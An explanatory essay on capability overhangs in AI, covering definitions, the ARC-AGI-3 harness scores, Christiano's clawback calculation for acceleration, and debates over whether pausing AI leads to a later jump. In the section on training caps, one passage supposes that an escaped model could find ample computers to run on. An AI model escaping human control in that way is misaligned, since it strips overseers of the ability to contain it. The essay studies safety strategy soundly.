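# Capability overhang and alignment work that advances AI capabilities: when modest gains are worth their risk

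## What is a capability overhang?

In writing about artificial intelligence, an overhang is progress that nobody has made yet but that someone could make quickly once they tried. One kind, a capability overhang, is the gap between what existing AI models could do if people used them well and what people know of them or get from them.

The term comes up mostly in arguments about AI safety. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment work is research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are very capable. The two are distinct, since a model can be good at chemistry and bad at following instructions, but in practice alignment work can also advance capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful, and a more useful model attracts money, so dangerous systems may arrive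 sooner than they would have. Some researchers reply that this risk is smaller than it looks, because gains that nobody takes today accumulate as an overhang, and a later project can take them all at once, when a sudden jump would do more harm. Judging that reply requires knowing which kind of unused progress it refers to, and people have used "overhang" for at least four.

### Getting more out of an existing model

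Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. Post-training is further training that shapes the result. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model towards answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly.

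Elicitation means drawing more ability out of an existing model. Sometimes a better prompt is enough. Other methods give the model tools such as a web browser, train it a little further, or add scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much such methods improve performance, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing power C uses the technique, and a model without it would have needed an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C.

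One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took roughly 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from the tools was at least 20 on those tests. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original run.

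These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could give only a lower bound. The gains also tend to be narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas a larger training run usually improves its performance on most tasks. The models surveyed are also now several generations old. Still, the survey is good evidence that a model can gain abilities after its release.

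It can be hard to tell where elicitation ends, because further training might make a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally, or it might give the model an ability that was previously out of its reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first "elicitation" and the second "creation", and warns against inferring which has happened from the name of the training method. Only abilities that elicitation can bring out are part of a model's overhang. For example, if a model finds a certain kind of proof once in a thousand attempts and training raises that to nine in ten, the training has elicited an ability the model already had. If no realistic number of attempts would have produced the proof before training, then training that enables the model to find it has created a new ability.

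### Four stocks of untaken progress

The oldest use of the term concerns hardware. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finally writes the software, there will be plenty of cheap hardware to run it on. Copies of the new system could soon outnumber human beings, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. This "computing overhang" is about running a human-level system once it exists, and the worry is that the transition would be abrupt. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant said that a hardware overhang can happen only once and had probably gone already.

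More recent writers usually use "compute overhang" to mean how much AI companies could suddenly scale up their *training* runs. The standard example is a pause in which a government caps the size of training runs, the supply of chips keeps growing, and the cap is removed some years later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models of what happens next. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and companies catch up with it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves companies two years behind where they would have been. The truth presumably lies in between, with companies catching up only partly, because they learn from each training run how to do the next one, which is ten times larger. If the cap stays in place, or the government lifts it gradually, there is no sudden jump, however many chips have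 accumulated.

People confuse the two hardware meanings. Stein-Perlman (2023) asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and reported in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that they disagreed, though a plurality thought it meant that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered that notion useless because very little hardware would be enough with sufficiently good methods. He advised defining the term at every use or dropping it.

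A capability overhang in an existing model consists of abilities that people have not yet discovered, and it does not require spare chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. He thought the applications people were seeing then were comparatively dumb, and that cleverer ones would emerge over months and years of collective discovery. This also meant that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse.

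People disagree about how large this gap is today. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that it is large because companies race to build the next model before they understand the current one. Untapped abilities then accumulate unnoticed, the essay argues, and a safety rule that takes effect when a model shows a dangerous ability may take effect too late. Several people who replied to the essay doubted this. One guessed that the gap had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because companies now use large-scale reinforcement learning to draw out what their models can do, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Another doubted that the best scaffolding available in three years would improve a current model more than the company's next model would improve on it in six months. The sceptics' case seems stronger for coding, where companies have a very strong commercial incentive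 to draw out their models' abilities. Some of them conceded that models may still have considerable unused ability in messier work, where success is hard to check.

An overhang can also exist in a whole area of research that is cheap to improve because few people have invested in it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task step by step. He observed that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered to overall performance, a small extra investment could produce a large jump. He called such neglect "dry tinder" because investment will rush in as soon as the incentives rise. This kind of overhang consists of easy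 discoveries that nobody has made yet, rather than hardware or an ability of a particular model. The argument for slower progress later rests mainly on it.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) gives the term a commercial meaning, the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary customers do with them. As evidence, it reports that among subscribers to the same $20 plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. This comparison measures how much customers differ from each other, and OpenAI concedes that it is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the models can do. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that heavier use would primarily benefit OpenAI. OpenAI already knows about and advertises the abilities in question, so this meaning of the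 term has little to do with the safety argument.

### One model, two scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, illustrate the idea. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one of two set-ups and 99.9% in the other.

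The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. A harness sends the model the state of the game, passes its moves back, and determines how much of the history the model can access. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the record when a game runs long. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, but that explains almost none of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

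An earlier episode suggests that memory accounts for much of this. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew, so Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compression, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

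So anyone who judged Astra by its Standard score alone would have badly underestimated what the same model could do in those games without retraining. That is a small capability overhang, at least for an outsider with a generic harness. It was hardly one for OpenAI, which already uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The gap between a plain test and ordinary commercial use was wide, but we can't tell from these scores how much further the best possible use would go.

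The two scores also don't measure progress over time, since ARC Prize published them on the same day for the same model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score is also a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The harness does not fully explain Astra's score, because Sol had much the same help in July and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

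### Three ways to add to capabilities

People working on AI safety may unintentionally make AI more capable. The literature calls this a "capabilities externality"; "capability side effect" is a plainer term. RLHF is the usual example. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved how well InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, followed instructions by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but produced no gains on many other language tests. Whether that counts as a large advance or a modest one in a useful area depends on which tests one cares about. Measuring what models can do also has side effects. Christiano defended publishing such measurements while granting that they may attract investment and may include small improvements in how to build an agent.

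Someone may instead bring out a particular ability early because it seems good for safety. Agents are again a candidate. Christiano considered them an unusually safe route to powerful AI because they work through steps that people can follow and reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker underlying model. Yet he was hesitant about deliberately speeding them up, and would "strongly discourage" doing so as a way of improving safety, since researchers who work only on capabilities will look for the same improvements anyway.

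The boldest course is to advance the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, with the aim of improving safety. A company might train a larger model now so that less of an overhang remains later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar argument based on the compute overhang.

These three courses differ in motive and probably in scale, but the same piece of engineering could fall under any of them, and a dangerous system that arrives a month early is just as dangerous if the speedup was a by-product. All three should therefore be judged by their counterfactual effect, which is the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. The question is then whether the added safety, together with any resulting slowdown in later progress, justifies having more capable systems sooner.

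## How can faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Suppose a safety researcher finds a better way to build language-model agents, and AI systems become as capable today as they would otherwise have been in ten days. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that dangerous systems will usually arrive less than ten days sooner as a result. Other people would have found the same improvement later, and because it has already been made, progress at that later stage will be slower than it would have been.

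### Where the lost time comes back

Christiano's main example is agents, the neglected area that he compared to dry tinder. If researchers find the easy improvements now, companies will have fewer left to find when agents become profitable, which will probably be when the underlying models are much stronger. He includes among these improvements the work of turning agents into valuable products for particular industries, which companies would have to do eventually.

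Higher spending on AI now also leaves companies less room to scale up suddenly later. A company that spends $10 million on training a model can quickly spend ten times as much if it sees a reason to, but a company that already spends $10 billion will struggle to. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano therefore prefers that the training runs for society-transforming AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He gives a similar example about chips. If AI companies bought every available graphics processor today, they could train bigger models next year. To scale up again, they would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make more processors, and after that for somebody to build new factories.

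The remaining part of the argument is that people who have not seen what AI systems can do will underestimate them, then change course abruptly when they discover their mistake. Christiano thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. He attributed ChatGPT's impact partly to a big gap between what people believed language models could do and what they could actually do. If ChatGPT had not closed that gap, he thought the release of GPT-4 probably would have. Overall, he expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

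*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI alignment company Conjecture, attacked the argument. In his reply, Christiano explained why only *part* of the lost time should come back. AI progress also depends on slower processes, such as making chips, training new researchers and building products. When AI looks more impressive, people put more effort into all of these, but they still take time. So a change that makes AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year.

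### The calculation

The clawback, *r*, is the number of days of slower progress later caused by each day of acceleration now. Christiano guessed that *r* is about 0.5 for work on language-model agents, and said he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. The relative value of later time, *k*, is the value of a day for technical safety work when AI systems are very powerful, divided by the value of a day now. He guessed that *k* is about 2, and in many cases much higher.

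If a piece of work speeds AI up by *a* days now, the world loses *a* days with today's systems and gains *ra* days with near-dangerous ones. The dangerous point therefore arrives sooner by

*a*(1 − *r*) days.

To find the net cost, count each lost day as 1 and each returned day as *k*. The cost, measured in present-day equivalents, is *a* − *rak*, or

*a*(1 − *rk*).

If *a* = 10, *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.5, the world loses ten days now and gets five back later. Each later day is worth 1.5 present days, so the five are worth 7.5. The net loss is 2.5 present days, compared with ten if the days regained are ignored.

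Acceleration breaks even when *rk* = 1, as it does with Christiano's central guesses of *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 2. Dangerous systems still arrive five days early in that case, but the world has lost ten ordinary days and gained five that are twice as useful.

The table gives the net cost of ten days of acceleration for other values. A negative number is a net benefit.

| Clawback (*r*) | Dangerous point arrives sooner by | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 1.5 | Cost if *k* = 2 | Cost if *k* = 3 |
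|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15 days | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 days | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 1 day | 1 | −3.5 | −8 | −17 |

Christiano's range for *r* is wide enough to support almost any conclusion. With *k* = 2, ten days of acceleration could mean a net loss of ten days or a net gain worth eight. His central guess gives exactly break-even, so a small error in *r* or *k* would turn the result into a gain or a loss. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that settling the question requires knowing how quickly people would have used up the overhang anyway and how much more safety work gets done in a day near the end.

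The timing of the returned days also matters. If other researchers would have made the same improvement next month, almost all of the acceleration disappears within a month, and *r* is close to 1. But the returned days are ordinary ones, with *k* close to 1, so both the harm and any possible benefit are small. Acceleration can do good only if the slowdown comes late, when extra time is unusually valuable.

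In the last stretch before dangerous systems, AI may be doing much of the research. Christiano pointed out that this wouldn't change *rk* if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally. If AI makes all research five times faster, people get five times as much safety work from each returned day, but an improvement that would have taken companies ten days to find takes them two. *k* is five times larger and *r* five times smaller, so *rk* stays the same. However, AI might not speed up both kinds of research equally.

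The formula leaves out some of what Christiano cared about. It counts only days, so making progress smoother doesn't change the result, but he worried about surprise partly because abrupt change is harder to handle even if the final date is the same. The formula also leaves out any direct contribution the work makes to safety. That contribution is the reason for doing most alignment research, and *a*(1 − *rk*) is only a side effect to weigh against it.

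### What Christiano concluded

Christiano claimed that acceleration does less harm than it appears to, without claiming that it is good. He said that losing one day now and getting half a day back later would probably be a positive trade. But he said he was ambivalent about whether to speed up or slow down agents, and he thought that increasing investment in AI generally was harmful on balance, though "much less bad than you might expect".

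People have sometimes attributed a stronger view to Christiano. In 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo referred to the overhang argument in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* in a way that a reader found misleading. Ngo agreed that his wording might suggest that Christiano favours some work mainly because it speeds AI up, and he changed it to say that preventing overhangs can largely offset the harms of faster progress. The reader still preferred the more accurate summary that the side effects are less bad than they first seem, since the work needs some other benefit to be worth doing.

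Christiano was more positive about acceleration in the past. He thought the risk would be lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and a larger number of worse computers. Scaling up further would have been prohibitively expensive, and governments would have found progress easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less spare hardware for running huge numbers of copies. By 2023 he thought further acceleration was harmful in expectation, partly because society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had.

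The formula helps explain the change because *k* compares later time with *present* time, so it falls as the present becomes more valuable. If society is already using its time well, *k* is close to 1, and acceleration does more harm than good unless the clawback is complete. So the argument gets weaker as dangerous systems get closer, and someone who accepted it in 2012 or 2023 has to redo the calculation before using it today.

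### Which kinds of progress give time back

In a footnote, Christiano added that *r* must average zero across all the inputs to AI progress, which rules out the most careless uses of the argument. If every input moved forward by one day, including chips, investment, algorithms and the training of researchers, the world would be where it would otherwise have been tomorrow. Dangerous systems would arrive one day sooner, and progress would not slow later to make up for the lost day.

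If some inputs have a positive *r*, others must therefore have a negative one. Suppose that software and hardware each contribute half of a normal day's progress, and that *r* is 0.5 for software. The half day of progress from software brings the dangerous point forward by a quarter of a day, so the half from hardware must bring it forward by three quarters of a day to make the total one day. This means *r* for hardware is −0.5, and a full day of acceleration from hardware alone brings the dangerous point forward by a day and a half.

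Ten days of progress can bring the end fifteen days closer if the progress comes from better chips, because hardware is slow and expensive to improve. Companies can still add the cheap software improvements later, on top of the new hardware. When the gain comes from cheap software instead, companies have used up the easy improvements and still have to wait for better chips.

Christiano thought that whether *r* was positive or negative depended on how much people already invest in an area. Areas with little investment can expand easily later, so they tend to have a positive *r*, while areas with heavy investment tend to have a negative one. He guessed that *r* was above zero for probably all software progress and spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. Agents were an unusually favourable case in 2023 because so few people were working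 on them, but an area stops being neglected once companies invest heavily in it.

His example of companies buying up graphics processors is harder to classify than he suggests, because its *r* could be positive or negative depending on how chip manufacturers respond. If they can't make chips any faster, a buying spree uses up a limited supply and progress slows afterwards. If the spree leads them to build factories earlier, it increases the quantity of hardware, the input with a negative *r*.

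*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) supports Christiano on software but casts doubt on his view of investment. In this model, a system's capability depends on how much its developers spend on training, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how much capability they get from each unit of computing power. Explosive progress begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, at which AI can do most intellectual work. Because the threshold is fixed, reducing one overhang before reaching it makes another larger. For example, companies that get there by spending more will have made fewer software improvements along the way, which leaves more for AIs doing research to find very quickly during the explosive period.

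The size of the effect depends on the assumption that a company can run many copies of a new model on the computers that trained it, so a larger training run leaves it able to run more copies. With this assumption, the peak speed of progress rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year when companies used up their room for extra investment three times as fast before the threshold. Without it, the peak rose only from 25.5 to 28. The numbers are only illustrative, since the author chose several parameters arbitrarily and said the model was not predictive. A commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it grows every year as the world spends more on AI chips. On that view, the model understates the benefit of spending early.

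In this model, whether early spending helps or hurts also depends on how much time is left before the threshold. If companies would have reached the most they could afford to spend by then anyway, spending early doesn't change the explosive period, and it gives people longer to study capable models. It does harm when timelines are short and the early money adds to what companies would otherwise have spent.

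### When closing an overhang clearly helps

Conjecture objected that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities, because closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. This is true, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who agrees that the work speeds AI up now (the *a* in the formula). He and Conjecture disagree about how much of that acceleration lasts.

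A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* made a more useful objection by asking when closing an overhang would be *obviously* good, and gave two conditions. It must be extremely likely that somebody would eventually close the overhang anyway, and closing it early must have no further effect on capabilities. For example, it must not lead anyone to invest more after an impressive demonstration, or to have new ideas because they had longer to experiment with the improved systems.

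The commenter illustrated this with an imaginary button, which is simpler than any real intervention. Suppose we know that dangerous AI is ten years away. Pressing the button makes five years of research happen instantly, after which all capabilities research stops for five years and then resumes where it would have been. Dangerous AI still arrives in ten years, so *r* = 1, but the world has spent five of those years with more advanced systems to study. Pressing the button is a good idea if that time is worth more than ordinary time.

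The expected clawback is smaller if there is a real chance that nobody else would ever have closed the overhang, since regulation might have prevented it or the field might have moved on to a different kind of AI. Suppose *r* would be 0.5 if others were going to close the overhang anyway, and zero if they weren't. If there is a 60% chance that they were, the average *r* is 0.3. With *k* = 2, ten days of acceleration then lead to a net loss of four days instead of none.

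Further investment can weaken the argument even more. Suppose a ten-day improvement in agents attracts investment that speeds up every input to AI, including chips, by another five days. Because *r* averages zero across all inputs, no later slowdown offsets those extra five days. AI progress could speed up further progress in several ways like this. AI Impacts lists revenue that companies can spend on larger models, easier recruitment of talented researchers, data from users, and AI tools that speed up research. A reader of Christiano's essay added that people who work on agents now will be better at building powerful ones when stronger models arrive. Christiano granted that better agents would attract investment in AI generally, and said that momentum was not completely straightforward. But he thought that both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI suggested slower progress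 later, and he hadn't seen anyone lay out the opposite case. Conjecture's claim that small early gains compound is one version of that case.

The commenter's conditions are demanding, and work can be worth doing without meeting them. Rejecting all work with some bad effect would rule out a lot of useful research. When another participant pressed this point, the commenter made a weaker claim instead, that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from having less time. That may well be right, but it is an estimate of *r* and *k*, and the commenter gave no numbers for either.

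The argument fails completely in one extreme case, which the commenter also described. Suppose the chips exist and the models are strong enough, so the overhang is all that separates us from dangerous AI, and only some piece of agent software is missing. Whoever writes that software immediately creates dangerous AI. No later period remains in which progress could be slower, so *r* is zero and the world loses all the time it had left.

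We might not recognise this situation if we were in it. Conjecture stressed that we have no good theory of which abilities are safe to add to which model, so an ability that is harmless in one generation could be dangerous in the next. Anyone who closes an overhang in a strong enough model therefore takes some risk of removing the last barrier.

Christiano took almost the opposite view of a similar case. He wrote that his position would be stronger if existing language models could already transform society with the right agent design. The most important thing then would be to notice the overhang, slow down progress past GPT-4, and get valuable work out of relatively safe models instead of overshooting badly. He and the commenter are imagining different things, since a system could transform society without escaping human control. But instead of the clawback, his reply now relies on agents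 built from weaker models being safer, and on companies choosing to slow down once they learn how much their existing models can do. If companies race ahead instead, finding the overhang early will only have brought the danger closer.

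## How quickly is an overhang used up?

Nobody can measure the clawback, *r*, directly, because we can't observe how AI would have developed otherwise. The most detailed arguments about its size come from the debate over pausing AI, where *r* works in reverse, as the share of the delay that companies later make up. If they stop for two years and later make up one of them, *r* is 0.5. Dangerous systems arrive a year later than they would have, but the world also loses a year of the period when systems are close to dangerous.

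The two models of a pause from AI Impacts mark the ends of the range for *r*. In the first, the field catches up fully after a pause, so *r* is 1. Progress depends only on the date, and neither a pause nor a burst of research changes anything in the long run. In the second, the field resumes at its old rate, so *r* is 0. Progress depends only on how far the field has already got, and any time lost or gained is permanent.

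Conjecture claims that early gains compound, but compounding alone can't make *r* negative. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a commenter considered the case where capability grows in proportion to its current level. A sudden gain then brings the dangerous point forward by exactly as long as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain, so *r* is zero. The same is true of any growth, however explosive, whose speed depends only on the level already reached, because a field that leaps ten days ahead is where it would have been in ten days. For *r* to be negative, the gain has to be lopsided, as with better chips, or attract money that would not otherwise have come.

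### Why a pause might end in a jump

Opponents of a pause argue that chips would keep improving during it. Video games, scientific computing and many other industries use the same hardware, so governments would find it much harder to stop hardware research than to cap training runs. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, roughly the trend for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, it would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If a government then lifted the cap all at once, companies could use all of that improvement immediately. Lifting it gradually would help, but opponents doubt that governments would keep to a careful schedule. They add that existing models would become more capable even during the pause, since cheaper computing would let them try more ideas and check their own work.

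ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) points out that each step up in capability needs a multiple of the previous step's computing power. A factor of 16 is therefore less than it sounds, and is better measured in years of ordinary progress.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that in an ordinary year companies triple their spending on the largest training runs, chips improve at the rate above, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. Together these multiply the *effective* computing power of the largest runs by about eight every year. The 16-fold improvement in chips over a ten-year pause then equals about 16 months of ordinary progress, and the other eight and a half years or so of progress are never made up.

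The result changes a lot if other inputs also keep improving. Under the same assumptions, the table shows what companies would regain after a three-year pause if they could use everything immediately.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Increase in effective computing power | Ordinary progress regained | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.3 times | 5 months | 0.13 |
| Chips, and algorithms at half speed | 6.5 times | 11 months | 0.30 |
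| Chips and algorithms | 18 times | 17 months | 0.47 |
| Chips, algorithms and the money available for training | about 500 times | 3 years | 1 |

Cheaper chips contribute least to the jump, though they get most of the attention in this debate. Progress fully recovers after a pause only if research continues at its normal speed and investors remain willing to spend 27 times as much on a single training run as they did three years earlier. Even the 500-fold jump in the last row is no larger than the three years of progress that the pause prevented.

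The last row also depends on the supply of chips and electricity. Investors may have the money ready, but companies can only spend it on chips that manufacturers have already made, and they need data centres with enough electricity to run them. If chip manufacturers and power companies did not expand during the pause, part of the recovery has to wait for them. But companies would probably keep buying chips to serve customers with existing models, and they could switch some of those chips to training quite quickly.

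A cap on training also leaves a different kind of spare computing power, because training a model takes far more processors than running it. A reader of AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about eight. Making a model three times larger multiplies the computing power needed to train it by nine but the power needed to run it by only three, so the gap widens as models grow. An escaped model could therefore find plenty of machines to run on, even if nobody was allowed to train another.

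### Why the recovery might be slow

The fullest reply to the opponents is *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later. The author separates the claim that a pause does harm overall from the claim that it helps less than it seems to. The first claim is much harder to defend because it requires the later rebound to do more damage than the pause prevents. That can happen, but the author thinks we should start out doubting it.

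The author imagines a field that normally gains one point of capability per period and so has ten points after ten periods. If a pause instead held the field at zero through the ninth period, and it gained all ten points in the tenth, researchers would have had almost no time with the more powerful models, so steady progress looks better. This comparison depends on three assumptions. The first is that danger begins at ten points, though it might begin at seven or even two. The second is that the field would gain all ten points at the end. The third is that what researchers learn from models that are not yet dangerous still holds for dangerous ones. The author accepts the third assumption for the sake of argument and disputes the second.

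A pause reduces demand for almost everything that goes into AI. Companies order fewer chips, so manufacturers invest less in chip design and factories. Investors put less money into research and into the software that large training runs need, and fewer people enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence. For example, a manufacturer has to build a factory before it can make chips there. More money can't speed up all of these steps, so the author expects that large parts of an overhang would take nearly as long to use up after a pause as they would have without one.

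This agrees with Christiano's rule that *r* averages zero across all inputs. A pause that stops every input equally only delays progress, with no rebound afterwards. A pause that stops only training runs, while chips, algorithms and funding keep growing, leaves a large overhang. The essay's author makes a similar point, and would be less surprised by a sharp jump if only one input had stopped.

Much depends on the kind of pause, and I don't think the author's broad one is the most likely. A government would more plausibly cap the largest training runs and leave everything else alone. Companies could then keep improving their algorithms on smaller models, and they would still earn money from existing ones. Chip manufacturers would lose some business from frontier training but keep their other customers. People planning a career in AI probably wouldn't change their minds unless they expected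 the cap to last many years. This kind of pause belongs in the middle rows of the table.

The author is also too confident in treating the 2023 shortage of AI chips as very strong evidence against a jump. The shortage shows that chip supply was limiting AI companies, and a pause would ease that limit if manufacturers kept producing. The shortage supports the author's case only if manufacturers who expanded cautiously during a boom would expand even more cautiously once their largest customers had stopped training.

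The essay's best point is that the harm from an overhang depends on how quickly companies use it up. Suppose that without a pause, dangerous models would have arrived two years after the first models close enough to dangerous to be really worth studying. If companies take two years or more to use up the overhang after a pause, researchers lose none of that time, but if companies take only six months, researchers lose eighteen months. The people who worry most about overhangs usually think that alignment research depends on those last years, and many of them expect there to be few. For them, a rebound does serious harm only if it takes months, and the author doubts that companies could use up a meaningful overhang that fast.

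The evidence has to show that progress speeds up after a pause by more than it would have by then without the pause.

### What limits training, and how long the rules last

Whether companies could catch up quickly depends first on what stops them from training much larger models today. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computing power. If it would have been nearly as good, the price of computing power was the main obstacle, and a pause during which that price falls would allow a jump in capabilities afterward. If it would have been far worse, companies also needed years of better methods and practice, which cheaper chips alone wouldn't replace. Stein-Perlman doesn't know the answer and doubts that history offers a good parallel.

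He also doubts that a cap would push companies into making faster progress on algorithms instead. People who are good at scaling up training runs may not be good at inventing new methods, and if a company could easily have made more algorithmic progress, it would probably have done so already. Some improvements are also possible, or worth using, only in large models, so a cap on large runs slows research on algorithms somewhat too. The second and third rows of the table differ by a guess about the size of this effect, which raises *r* from 0.30 to 0.47.

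The overhang matters only if companies eventually get to use it. A cap could end suddenly if it expires, a court finds it illegal, or a government panics about a foreign rival. Companies might also evade it by moving abroad or by training below the size that inspectors can detect. Stein-Perlman advises anyone designing a cap to decide in advance what will replace it, such as safety audits of each large training run. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, create hardly any overhang.

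Panic about a rival is less likely if the rival slows down too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and draw on the same pool of knowledge through hiring and purchases. When the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy. China is also short of chips. ChinaTalk concludes that American restrictions on computing power would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Keeping some of the lead would remove one of the main reasons to lift a cap in a hurry.

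### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) gives "No" as the short answer to its title. It looked for historical cases in which something outside a technology halted its progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The researcher checked 135 entries in a database of costs and production, 21 case studies of technological records, and several hundred graphs in all. The researcher looked for a steady trend, then a gap, then a burst of growth back to the trend, and investigated the cause whenever this pattern appeared.

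The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once builders of record-breaking cars could get them, the record rose quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people had much money at stake in the record, so jet engines may have gone unused for longer than they would have in a more important industry.

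Other graphs showed the pattern expected from an overhang, but for different reasons. Optical cables made no progress for some years and then caught up, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three improvements at the same time. Particle accelerators also improved in spurts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Prohibition in the United States looked promising as an example because the government banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry elsewhere kept improving. AI Impacts found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered the growth of the US Navy between the world wars, but no other great power's navy followed the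 same pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on international tension than on technology.

AI Impacts offers three explanations for the lack of examples:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later.
- A ban dispels hype. Investors can come back quickly, but talented people who have moved into other careers come back slowly, if at all.
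- A ban on a technology reduces demand for its inputs. Fast cars use hardly any of the world's jet engines, whereas AI uses a large share of its most advanced chips.

The evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs suggest. Probably very few of them show an outside force stopping a technology while its inputs kept improving, which is the relevant case, and the study doesn't count how many do. A reader also objected on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not AI research continues. The study is good evidence against treating a full rebound as the default, but it doesn't establish whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.5.

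It also applies only partly to a safety researcher deciding whether to develop a better way of building agents, because all three explanations are about bans. If the researcher holds back, investors don't leave, students don't change careers and chip manufacturers don't cancel factories. The rest of the field keeps growing, so someone else is likely to find the improvement fairly soon. This leaves a narrower gap than any pause would, and it should close faster.

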